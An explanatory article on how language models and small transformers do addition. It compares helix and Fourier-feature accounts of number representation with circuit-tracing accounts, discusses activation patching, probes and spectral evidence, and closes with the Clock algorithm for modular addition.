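# How neural networks do arithmetic, explained by their representations of numbers and by their computational steps

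## Two ways to explain how a network adds

A neural network uses many numerical weights to turn inputs into outputs. Training sets those weights automatically, through small corrections over many examples, so nobody writes down the procedure the network learns. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to reverse engineer this procedure by finding which quantities a trained network computes internally and how it gets from those to an answer. Addition is a popular test case, partly because the set of problems can be small enough to test completely. Two numbers between 0 and 99 give 10,000 problems, all with known answers.

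The running example for language models is 36+59=95. A language model predicts how a text continues, so it solves the problem by continuing "36+59=" with "95". In February and March 2025, two research teams published explanations of how models do this. One describes angles on circles and the other describes rough estimates and a memorised table of digits, so they seem at first to have little in common.

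### The parts of a transformer

Both teams studied transformers, the network design behind most language models. A transformer processes text in units called tokens. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) worked mainly with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. GPT-J has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 361, so 36 and 59 take one token position each.

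Every position has its own vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in GPT-J, which changes from layer to layer. This running state is the residual stream. Each of the 28 layers adds two things to it:

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $h^{l-1}$ is the residual stream before layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is the output of the layer's attention part, and $m^{l}$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). An activation is any such internal value at one place during one run.

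Attention moves information between positions. Each position has access only to itself and to earlier positions, as *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains in its introduction for non-experts. So the vector at the token 36 cannot contain anything about 59, which comes later. The network has to combine the two numbers at a later position, and GPT-J forms the sum at the last token of the prompt.

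The MLP layer processes each position separately, using many neurons (16,384 per layer in GPT-J). Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the entries of the residual stream, called its preactivation. A nonlinearity then transforms the preactivation, in the simplest version by setting negative values to zero. The neuron multiplies its own fixed vector by the result and adds it to the stream. For example, if a neuron's preactivation is a + b − 90, then 36+50 gives −4 and the neuron adds nothing, while 36+59 gives 5 and it adds five times its vector. Weighted sums alone could not separate small sums from large ones in this way.

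After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The model gets 36+59 right when the token 95 has the highest logit.

### Periods and Fourier features

Some properties of numbers repeat as you count up. The last digit runs from 0 to 9 and starts again, so 6, 16, 26 and 36 all end in 6. The interval after which a property repeats is its period, written T. T is 10 for the last digit, 2 for whether a number is even or odd, and 100 for the last two digits together.

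A circle is a natural way to store a repeating property. Picture a dial with ten marks, on which the number a points at an angle of 36 degrees times a. The number 36 goes round three full times and stops at 216 degrees, on the mark for 6. The number 59 stops at 324 degrees, on the mark for 9. Two coordinates fix where the hand points:

$$\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{10}a\right),\qquad \sin\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{10}a\right)$$

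For 36 they come to about −0.81 and −0.59. If a network's activations have one direction along which the cosine varies and another along which the sine varies, that pair of directions is a Fourier feature with period 10. (The name comes from Fourier analysis, the standard method for splitting a pattern into waves of different periods.)

Adding two numbers' angles on the dial gives the last digit of their sum. For example, 216 and 324 degrees make 540, or one and a half turns, so the hand stops at 180 degrees, on the mark for 5, the last digit of 95. But 5, 85 and 95 all share that mark, so a network that has only this dial cannot determine the full sum. It also needs a longer period or some measure of size.

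### Testing what a network uses

Finding a circle in the activations does not show that the model uses it. Lincroft and colleagues distinguish techniques that read the internal state, which show what a model represents, from techniques that change it, which show what the model uses. The evidence on addition relies heavily on the second kind.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another and measures the effect on the output. Run the model on 36+59 and save the residual stream at the token 36. Then run it on 32+59, with the saved activation in place of the one at 32. If the logit for 95 goes up, the copied activation carries something that distinguishes 36 from 32. Kantamneni and Tegmark score the result as

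$$LD = \text{logit}_{\text{patched}}(a+b) - \text{logit}_{\text{corrupted}}(a+b)$$

where "corrupted" means the run on the altered problem without the patch. They average this over 100 pairs of prompts.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching traces only the difference between the two prompts, so the choice of altered problem determines what the test can detect. If the experimenter had replaced 36 with 46, the test would have detected components that track the tens digit and missed any that track only the last digit.

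The direction of copying also affects what the experiment tests. Copying an activation from the correct run into the altered one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary for keeping the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that neither result implies the other. If a model needs both a last-digit signal and a size signal to reach 95, corrupting either one ruins the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If the model has two redundant last-digit signals, corrupting one changes nothing, and a careless experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it.

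Ablation removes an activation by overwriting it with zeros or with its average over many prompts. For example, one could zero the output of a single MLP layer and check whether 95 still has the highest logit. Ablation is less precise than patching because an activation carries many pieces of information, and zeroing it deletes them all, perhaps including the information that the text is a sum.

A component's total effect is the full change in the answer when an experimenter changes that component. Its direct effect is the part that reaches the logits without passing through any later component. For example, MLP layer 18 of GPT-J can raise the logit for 95 directly, and its output also feeds layer 19, which may raise the same logit. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) illustrates the distinction with three nodes, where A acts on B both directly and through C. Setting A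 to a new value measures its total effect on B. Path patching measures the direct effect by changing only the value that passes straight from A to B. A component with a large total effect and a small direct one affects the answer mainly through later layers.

### Starting from codes, starting from steps

A representation-based explanation starts with how the network encodes a quantity in its activations, then describes how the network uses that encoding. A computation-based explanation starts with what each part of the network computes from its inputs and how the parts pass their outputs to one another.

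Kantamneni and Tegmark (February 2025) explain addition by how the model represents numbers. In their account, a model adding 36 and 59 encodes each number as a helix, a code made of one line and several circles. Attention brings both codes to the last token, where MLP layers combine them into the code of 95, much as one adds angles on a clock face. Later MLP layers turn the code of 95 into a high logit for the token 95.

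The computation-based account came a month later, on 27 March 2025. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the same problem, 36+59, through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They describe the computation in terms of features, which are units of a second, more interpretable network that they trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers. In their account, some features respond to the endings 6 and 9, and others to the rough size of the two numbers. A lookup-table feature for "6 plus 9" promotes answers that end in 5, while a parallel path promotes answers near 92. The number that fits both best is 95, and it gets the highest logit.

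Kantamneni and Tegmark say they do not know exactly how the model turns the codes for a and b into the code for a+b. They suspect it uses a trigonometric identity, cos(a+b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but could not isolate that calculation in the model. Knowing the code is not enough to infer the mechanism. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a comparison of number codes across models, reports that models can learn similar representations of numbers and still differ fundamentally in the functional structure they have learned.

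 Two models with the same circles in their activations may therefore add in different ways.

By contrast, Ameisen and colleagues describe the steps but not the format in which the residual stream carries a property such as "ends in 6". They leave finding that representational basis to future work. They also acknowledge that their features may not be the most economical way to divide up the computation.

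Each account is thus vague roughly where the other is specific, and Ameisen and colleagues call their focus on steps "complementary" to Kantamneni and Tegmark's work. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides the research differently. It puts Kantamneni and Tegmark under "algorithmic" evidence and studies of rule-of-thumb neurons under "heuristic" evidence, and presents these as opposing views. Explanations based on representations and those based on steps differ in where they start, and a single study can use both approaches. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses causal tests to locate the parts of activation space that Llama-3.1-8B uses for addition, then examines the geometry inside them.

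The contrast is older than language models. In 2021 David Barack and John Krakauer described two views of how to explain cognition in the brain. The Sherringtonian view, named after Charles Sherrington, who worked on reflexes, puts particular neurons and their connections first. The Hopfieldian view, named after John Hopfield, who worked on distributed networks, puts representational spaces first, along with the movements and transformations within them; single neurons matter only through what they contribute to those spaces. Barack and Krakauer favoured the Hopfieldian view. *Representation Engineering* (2023) applied the distinction to AI, classed research on neurons and circuits as Sherringtonian, and argued that the Hopfieldian approach had shown more promise for higher-level cognition. Neuroscientists have also tried to reconcile the two views, and Barack and Krakauer took part in a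 debate on this at the CCN conference, *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023). More recently, *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) proposes that local connections generate distributed patterns once signals have travelled along many of them, which may resolve the conflict. The two explanations of addition match these views only loosely, because Kantamneni and Tegmark trace their helix down to individual neurons, and the features that Ameisen and colleagues describe are not neurons.

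### When two accounts describe one mechanism

It is hard to check whether the two explanations are complementary, especially because the two teams concentrated on different models. The three conditions below were devised for this comparison and do not come from a published paper.

1. One can write each computational step as a function of the represented quantities.
2. An intervention described in one account has the effect that the other account predicts.
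3. No large causal effect falls outside both accounts.

For 36+59, writing a step as a function of the represented quantities would mean calculating the preactivation of the "6 plus 9" feature from the positions of 36 and 59 on their circles. With enough periods, sines and cosines can reproduce any pattern over the numbers from 0 to 99, so such a formula always exists. Finding one is therefore informative only if it uses just the few periods that the model has been shown to represent.

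A formula can also fit well without being what the network uses, so interventions are stronger evidence than a good fit. Suppose the network is adding 36 to a number ending in 9, and an experimenter changes only the period-10 code at the token 36, from 6 to 7. If lookup tables work from that code, the "6 plus 9" feature should turn off, a "7 plus 9" feature should turn on, and the answer should end in 6 instead of 5. The experimenter can also test the next step by switching off "6 plus 9" and switching on "7 plus 9" directly, which should change the period-10 code of the sum from 5 to 6.

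Such results need careful reading, because the effect that patching assigns to one component also includes interaction effects, which depend on the state of other components. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a circuit in the small language model GPT-2, where components whose importance depended on others either went undetected or looked more important than they were. The same problem is likely in addition by parallel paths, since the last digit and the rough size yield 95 only when combined. It would therefore take a consistent pattern of failed predictions, rather than a single one, to settle much.

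No large effect should fall outside both accounts, because both could describe the same part of the computation and leave out the rest. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the model may use other methods besides their clock-like procedure, and two accounts that match on one method could both omit another. Ameisen and colleagues also hold attention patterns fixed, so their graphs show what information moves between tokens but not why it moves. Omissions are harder to notice when a model has backup components, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe as taking over when an experimenter disables another component. In one study, these backups made up for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution, which makes the disabled component look less important than it is. There is no sharp threshold for a "large" effect, but a reasonable test is to ablate everything that neither account describes and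 see whether the model still adds about as well as before.

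## How language models represent numbers

For a language model to compute 36+59, its vectors at the tokens 36 and 59 must differ from those at 35 and 69 in a way that later layers can use. Kantamneni and Tegmark began their study of GPT-J by looking for that difference. They ran the model on the integers from 0 to 360, one at a time, and saved the residual stream after layer 0, the first of 28 layers. They analysed this layer's output instead of the raw token vectors because earlier work had shown that the layer matters for arithmetic.

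### Waves and a line in GPT-J

The saved activations form a table with one row per number and 4,096 columns. Each column is a series of values, and a Fourier transform measures how strongly each period appears in it. Kantamneni and Tegmark averaged these strengths over all columns and found sharp peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, along with many strong components at long periods. Tianyi Zhou and colleagues had first reported the peaks at 2, 5 and 10 in pretrained models in 2024.

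Periods 2 and 10 are easy to explain in decimal numbers. Period 5 is less obvious, but periods 2 and 5 together determine the last digit. For example, 59 is odd and leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and 9 is the only digit with both properties.

The peak at period 2 is less secure than those at 5 and 10. It disappears when the analysis covers 361 numbers instead of 360. A Fourier transform tests only periods that fit into the range a whole number of times, and 2 does not divide 361. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge this limitation and call the spectral analysis preliminary. They kept period 2 because it mattered in their later causal tests.

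These activations have a linear component as well as circles. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For the numbers 0 to 360, position along the first direction breaks sharply at 100, which suggests that GPT-J has a separate code for three-digit numbers. From 0 to 99, position along the first direction rises almost linearly with the number. In a summary on the Alignment Forum, Subhash Kantamneni gives another reason to expect a linear component: it is unclear how a model could tell which of two numbers is greater from periodic features alone.

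The long periods were harder to interpret because a simple upward slope also produces strong long-period components, so a peak there need not mean that there is a circle. Of these, Kantamneni and Tegmark cautiously kept only period 100, partly because it was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10. The choice is therefore partly an assumption and needs support from the causal tests.

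### Fitting the helix

The proposed code combines the line and the circles. For a number $a$ at layer $l$,

$$h_a^l = C\,B(a)^{\top}$$

$$B(a)=\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]$$

$B(a)$ is a short list of functions of the number $a$. $C$ is a matrix whose columns are directions in the residual stream, one for each function. With a single period, the points lie on an ordinary helix, like the coils of a spring. With the four periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, four circles share one line, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a generalised helix.

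For 36, the nine entries of $B$ are:

| Function | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 36 (the number itself) | – |
| Period 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Period 5 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Period 10 | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Period 100 | −0.64 | 0.77 |

For 46, only the line and the two entries at period 100 change. The sine at period 2 is zero for every whole number, so only eight functions distinguish one whole number from another.

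Each number from 0 to 99 has its own position on the circle with period 100, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise would turn 36 into 37. On the circle with period 10, neighbours are 36 degrees apart. The short periods therefore provide precision, while the long period and the line provide the number's approximate size.

To find $C$, Kantamneni and Tegmark used PCA to reduce the activations at the first number's token to 100 dimensions. This loses essentially nothing, because the token comes before the second number and there are only 100 possible first numbers. They then used linear regression to find the coefficients that best reproduce those 100 coordinates from the functions in $B(a)$, and reversed the PCA step to turn the coefficients into directions in the full 4,096-dimensional stream. They repeated the fit at each layer and for every combination of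 one to four periods, so the smallest version has three functions and the largest has nine.

The directions in the fit are mostly at right angles to one another, except that the direction for the sine at period 100 overlaps with that of the line. Circles with longer periods tend to be larger.

They also tested whether numbers left out of the fit land where the helix predicts. They fitted a helix with period 100 to all numbers that do not end in 3, then projected the ones that do (3, 13, ..., 93) onto it. Each landed roughly in its proper place, with 93 between 89 and 95. They take this as evidence that the numbers lie on a continuous curve rather than being 100 unrelated points.

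### Patching with the fitted helix

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix to add, Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated the activation patching experiment with the reconstruction $C\,B(36)^{\top}$ in place of the real activation of 36. They copied this reconstruction into a run on 32+59. If the logit for 95 rises about as much as it does with the real activation, the nine functions contain most of the information the model needs about the first number.

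They compared the helix with four alternatives:

- the full activation, which gives a practical ceiling
- the first nine PCA components of the real activation
- the circles without the line
- a polynomial with the terms $a, a^2, \dots, a^9$

PCA is a demanding comparison because it keeps the nine dimensions with the most variation and uses the model's actual values along them. The polynomial has as many functions as the helix, but none of them are periodic. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the same comparison on five other tasks, using only prompts that GPT-J answers correctly. Each score is the increase in the right answer's logit at the layer where that method works best.

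| Task | Full activation | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 (even or odd) | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| solve x − a = 0 for x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

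For addition, the helix achieves 86 per cent of the full effect, PCA 74 per cent and the polynomial 37 per cent. Removing the line from the helix reduces the effect by only 0.38, so the circles account for most of the helix's effect. The pattern is similar for subtracting 23.

PCA outperforms the helix on rounded division, on multiplication by 1.5 and on solving x − a = 0. In the last task the model only has to repeat a, yet the helix achieves just 68 per cent of the full effect, so the activation must contain information about the number that the helix doesn't capture. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that there may be additional structure, but remain confident that the model uses the helix for addition.

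The row for even and odd numbers deserves little weight because it probably does not measure a precise code for parity. All the effects in it are small, and the polynomial scores 0.88 even though a ninth-degree polynomial cannot alternate 99 times from 0 to 99, as parity does.

Two controls by Kantamneni and Tegmark make it unlikely that the helix's results come from overfitting with its nine functions. In one, they shuffled the numbers before fitting, so that the activation for 36 might be labelled 81, and the resulting helix had no meaningful causal effect. In the other, they fitted the helix on 80 per cent of the numbers and patched with the remaining 20 per cent, and it still did better than PCA.

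To test whether the helix is also necessary, they deleted only its directions from the residual stream. This damaged addition about as much as deleting the whole activation at that layer. The patching results also held for the second number in GPT-J, and for the first number in two other models, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In those two models, the helix and circles beat the alternatives for most of the numbers of functions tried.

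### Digits or magnitude

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) argues that models store each decimal digit on its own circle. Its first evidence comes from addition errors. When Llama 3 8B gets 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833 wrong, it is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. In 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most wrong answers differed from the correct one by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the model stored only a noisy magnitude, its wrong answers would cluster close to the correct one.

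They then trained probes, which are small models that predict a property from another network's activations. Each probe learned two directions that place one digit on a circle with ten positions. On numbers up to 2,000 that were left out of training, the probes recovered every digit 91 per cent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B, averaged over layers from 3 upwards. In most other bases, accuracy stayed below about 20 per cent. Probes that placed the whole number on a single circle recovered it less than 1 per cent of the time.

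This description agrees with the helix on the last digit, since a circle for the last digit has period 10. The two differ on the tens digit. On a circle for the tens digit, 30 to 39 all share one position and 40 is 36 degrees further on, while on the helix's circle with period 100, each step from 30 to 40 is 3.6 degrees. The test with numbers ending in 3 does not clearly distinguish the two, because a circle for the tens digit would also place 93 near the other nineties.

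In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) propose that models represent a number's value along a line. They trained linear probes, which predict a property from a weighted sum of the activation's entries, to recover the base-2 logarithm of numbers with 2 to 10 digits. Predictions correlated highly with the true values in LLaMA-2 and Mistral models, but fewer than half came within 1 per cent of the number at any layer. The high correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the number of digits alone accounts for about 99 per cent of the variation in the logarithm if the numbers are spread evenly within each length. Zhu and colleagues found that early layers mainly track length, although predictions were much closer in the middle layers.

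A line can represent the size of numbers and still be too imprecise for exact addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number activations that explained 99.7 per cent of the variation in the data. When they added pairs of points on the line and took the nearest number as the answer, they got fewer than 20 per cent of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80 per cent right. Tiny errors along a line are enough to change the answer, which suggests why a model might use circles even though addition is a linear operation.

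### Why a spectral peak is not enough

Much of the case for circular codes starts from Fourier spectra, but there is a serious objection to this evidence. *Convergent Evolution*, by Deqing Fu and four co-authors, shows that a model's number embeddings (the vectors it assigns to number tokens before its first layer) can have a large Fourier peak at period 10 even when no linear probe can recover the last digit from them.

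Write $e(n)$ for the embedding of the number $n$, with $n$ running from 0 to $N-1$. The strength of the spectrum at frequency $\nu$ is the squared length of

$$F_\nu=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}e(n)\,\exp(-2\pi i\nu n)$$

A pattern that repeats every $T$ numbers can have any shape, so its power may sit at $1/T$ and at multiples of it. The total is

$$\Phi_T=\sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1}\lVert F_{\ell/T}\rVert^2$$

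Their theorem has two parts, for any period $T$ that divides $N$:

1. If $\Phi_T=0$, no linear probe can recover the remainder of $n$ after division by $T$ better than chance.
2. For any $T$ of at least 2, $\Phi_T$ can be as large as you like while no linear classifier does more than a tiny amount better than chance.

The proof of part 1 uses averages. $\Phi_T$ is proportional to how far apart the average embeddings of the remainder groups are. If it is zero, numbers ending in 6 have the same average embedding as numbers ending in 7, and so on. Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier that the experiments use, then can't succeed when it trains on all the numbers. Another linear rule can still beat chance, though. Suppose three even numbers have the embeddings −2, 1 and 1, and three odd numbers have 2, −1 and −1. Both groups average zero, yet the rule "positive means even" gets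 four out of six right. A nonzero $\Phi_T$ is therefore necessary for the probes in question, but calling it necessary for every linear rule is slightly too strong.

Part 2 rests on an explicit example, in which each embedding is a single number:

$$e(n)=Ar+Bm$$

Here $r$ is the remainder after dividing $n$ by $T$, and $m$ is how many whole times $T$ goes into $n$. With $T=10$ and numbers up to 99, $r$ is the last digit and $m$ is the tens digit. We can keep $A$ at 1 and compare a small $B$ with a large one.

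| n | r | m | e(n) with B = 0.01 | e(n) with B = 20 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 6.00 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 7.00 | 7 |
| 36 | 6 | 3 | 6.03 | 66 |
| 37 | 7 | 3 | 7.03 | 67 |
| 96 | 6 | 9 | 6.09 | 186 |
| 97 | 7 | 9 | 7.09 | 187 |

With $B=0.01$, the embeddings of numbers ending in 6 lie between 6.00 and 6.09, and those of numbers ending in 7 start at 7.00. Nine cut-offs, at 0.5, 1.5 and so on, separate the ten last digits perfectly. With $B=20$, the embeddings are in counting order, so any ten consecutive embeddings include each last digit once.

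If numbers lie along a line in counting order, a linear classifier that predicts their last digit can divide the line into at most ten intervals and give each interval one answer. That answer is correct once in every ten consecutive numbers, and each of the nine boundaries between intervals can add at most one more correct answer. The classifier can therefore get at most 19 of 100 numbers right, compared with 10 by guessing. For 1,000 numbers, the maximum is 10.9 per cent.

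The peak at period 10 is the same in both cases. The average embedding of numbers ending in $r$ is $A r+4.5B$. Every group has the same $4.5B$, so the distances between the averages do not depend on $B$. For $A=1$, $\Phi_{10}$ is 825 whether $B$ is 0.01 or 20. The spectrum measures how far apart the group averages are, but not whether the groups overlap.

Real embeddings have many dimensions, so a probe can combine several directions. If another direction carried only the tens digit, a probe could subtract it and recover the last digit. Whether this works depends on how the scatter within each group is oriented relative to the differences between groups. A spectrum that sums power over all dimensions doesn't show that orientation.

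### How training affects the number code

The overlap also occurs in trained networks. *Convergent Evolution* trained several language models on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. The models had roughly 300 million parameters and represented each number from 0 to 999 as a single token. They included a transformer; a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older recurrent design that processes text one token at a time; and a Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design.

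The researchers scored their probes with Cohen's κ, which is 0 at chance and 100 for perfect classification. All three networks had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. For period 2, the transformer scored 96 and the Gated DeltaNet 95. For period 10, the transformer scored 85, or roughly 87 per cent correct, and the Gated DeltaNet 78. The LSTM stayed at chance for every period, although its total power at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. Adding residual connections, which pass a layer's input directly to its output, raised the LSTM's scores to 85 for period 2 and 39 for period 10.

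Even without a network, the raw frequencies of number tokens in the text had the same peaks. People write round numbers such as 50 and 100 more often than 47 or 103, and this alone creates a repeating pattern. When the team retrained the transformer on altered data or with restricted access to context, the peaks remained every time, but the probes' scores for the last digit fell.

| Change in training | κ at period 10 |
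|---|---:|
| None | 85.4 |
| No more than 8 numbers can interact within a sequence | 77.2 |
| Context limited to 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| No more than 2 numbers can interact | 53.0 |
| Context limited to 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| No interaction between numbers | 45.0 |
| Context limited to 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number redrawn at random, keeping overall frequencies | chance |

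The last row preserves how often each number occurs but destroys its connection with the surrounding words and numbers. If the model had learned little beyond frequency, we would expect peaks without readable digits. The other rows indicate that the surrounding text and nearby numbers both help make a number's last digit readable, but neither accounts for the whole effect.

The unaltered model also learned 6-digit and 9-digit addition faster than the model trained on redrawn numbers. This fits the idea that readable digits are useful, but the redrawn data had lost almost everything a model can learn about numbers from text, so the faster learning could have other causes.

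The researchers also trained transformers from scratch on addition alone, with a token for each group of up to three digits. With numbers of up to nine digits, the spectra had clear peaks and the probes scored nearly perfectly at periods 2, 5 and 10. But when every number and sum fit in one token, the spectra varied with the training method and the random starting weights, and the probes stayed near chance.

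The difference comes from what the model has to output. Suppose the last groups of two long numbers are 789 and 456. Their sum is 1,245, so the model must output 245 and carry 1. The 245 is the remainder when 1,245 is divided by 1,000, and 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000. When sums never exceed 999, nothing wraps around and the task doesn't favour any particular period. A model can add without this code in its embeddings. One of the single-token networks learned to solve sums absent from its training data, although probes could not recover the last digit from its embeddings.

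The number base used in training also affects whether remainders can be read from the model. Training on 6-digit sums in base 15 produced readable remainders for division by 3, 5 and 15. Training in base 16 did not produce the expected peaks, and probes did no better than chance. The researchers attribute the difference to factorisation, because a network can divide the problem into smaller independent ones if the base is the product of two smaller numbers with no common divisor above 1. This is true of 10 and 15 but not of 16.

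### Present, readable and used

Evidence about how a language model represents numbers has three levels: a pattern may be present in the activations, a linear probe may be able to read it out, and the model may use it to produce answers. Each claim needs a different experiment.

Spectra show only that a pattern is present. This applies to Kantamneni and Tegmark's original peaks in GPT-J and to comparisons between models. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the 63 strongest frequencies in the number embeddings of models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found perfect agreement. Given the LSTM and word-count results, this agreement could partly reflect shared habits in written text.

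Probes give strong evidence that a linear readout can recover a number or its digits from large language models. *Convergent Evolution* reports nearly perfect probes for periods 2, 5 and 10 in eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. The LSTM is therefore more a reason for caution about method than a reason to doubt that large models have readable digits. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that wave-based probes recover numbers from real embeddings but score zero on two controls, random vectors and shuffled embeddings, so the structure does not come from the probes alone.

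Probes can also recover numbers from a model's representations of ordinary sentences. Štefánik and colleagues tested six models on sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking, and their probes recovered the numbers with over 90 per cent accuracy in most cases. Probes trained on sentences also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained only on artificial arithmetic prompts worked poorly on sentences. A direction found with prompts such as "36+59=" may therefore be partly specific to those prompts.

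A number that can be recovered from a model's activations does not necessarily affect its answer. Zhu and colleagues could recover each input number at every later position in the prompt, but when they patched the positions that held ordinary words, the answer hardly changed, except when they patched the last token. They conclude that the model carries the number along at most of these positions without using it.

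Only interventions can show that a model uses a particular representation of numbers, and their results vary in precision. The most precise evidence about how models represent the numbers being added comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark, who replaced an activation with a reconstruction built from nine functions. The reconstruction had 86 per cent of the effect of the real activation. Zhu and colleagues shifted Mistral-7B's activations along the direction they had identified with magnitude, and the answer increased in up to 73 per cent of cases, though they counted any increase as a success. One shift changed the answer to 2936+3519 from 6455 to 12515, so the test shows little more than that the direction influences the size of the answer.

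Levy and Geva tested a more specific prediction in Llama 3 8B. Rotating the circle that represents the tens digit by half a turn, for example, should change 375 to 325. Such rotations of a single digit's circle produced exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases and a close one in about half. An intervention on a line aimed at a specific number succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. The digit circles therefore have some causal role, but Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may also hold other copies of the number, given the low rate of exact changes. They also had to multiply the altered component by 19. *Arithmetic in the Wild* used a factor of 10 to steer the Fourier features of the sum in Llama-3.1-8B, and interprets the need for such a large factor as a sign that these features may not fully control later computation.

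Fourier features seem to account for more of the effect in some models than in others. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, searched for the directions that control the answer without assuming that these directions form circles. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted a set of 22 directions until swapping the values along them between two runs also swapped the answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 11 directions that best matched Fourier features accounted for 84 per cent of the full effect. In Gemma4-12B-it, a newer model that accepts both text and images, they accounted for only 23 per cent. The comparison does not isolate the cause of this difference, because the models also split numbers into tokens differently. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, while Llama has single tokens for numbers up to 999.

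The Gemma experiments also show that a test can easily miss a direction's causal role if it measures only the next digit the model writes. Of the 22 directions, 13 contain the number but have no direct influence on which digit the output layer chooses next. Juan and colleagues took pairs of answers with the same first digit and swapped the values along these 13 directions. The first digit stayed the same, but the second digit changed to match the other answer in 77.6 per cent of cases.

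## One circular code, several computations: modular addition in small networks

Two networks can both have circles in their activations and still add in different ways. The clearest evidence comes from small networks trained only on modular addition, which wraps round at a fixed number called the modulus. The result of $a+b \bmod p$ is the remainder after dividing $a+b$ by $p$. Clocks use modulus 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. With modulus 113, 36+59 is still 95, but 80+59 wraps round from 139 to 26.

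Researchers can examine every weight in such a network and run it on every pair of numbers (12,769 pairs for modulus 113). Its weights are also used only for modular addition, whereas GPT-J's are used for every kind of text it can continue.

### The Clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Its residual stream has 128 entries, and its MLP layer has 512 neurons with the ReLU nonlinearity, which sets negative values to zero. The prompt is $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and the network gives its answer at the equals sign. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

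From the trained weights they worked out a procedure that Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, later called the Clock algorithm:

1. The embeddings place $a$ and $b$ on several circles. For a frequency $k$, let $w=2\pi k/p$. The point for $a$ is then $(\cos wa,\ \sin wa)$. It goes round the circle $k$ times as $a$ goes from 0 to $p$, so the period is $p/k$.

2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two points into the point for the sum:

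$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. The output weights compare this point with the point for each possible answer $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c))=\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc)+\sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

4. The logit for $c$ is a weighted sum of these scores over all the frequencies.

The score in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. The network can compute this score without multiplying activations together, because $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$ are constants that it can store as weights. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies one input's code by the other's.

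A single frequency rarely separates the correct answer clearly from all the others. For 36+59 with $k=14$, the correct answer, 95, scores 1 and 96 scores 0.71, but 87 and 103 both score 0.998, because eight steps at this frequency make almost one full turn. The network Nanda and colleagues studied also used the frequencies 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 95 scores 5, while 87 and 103 score about 1.4.

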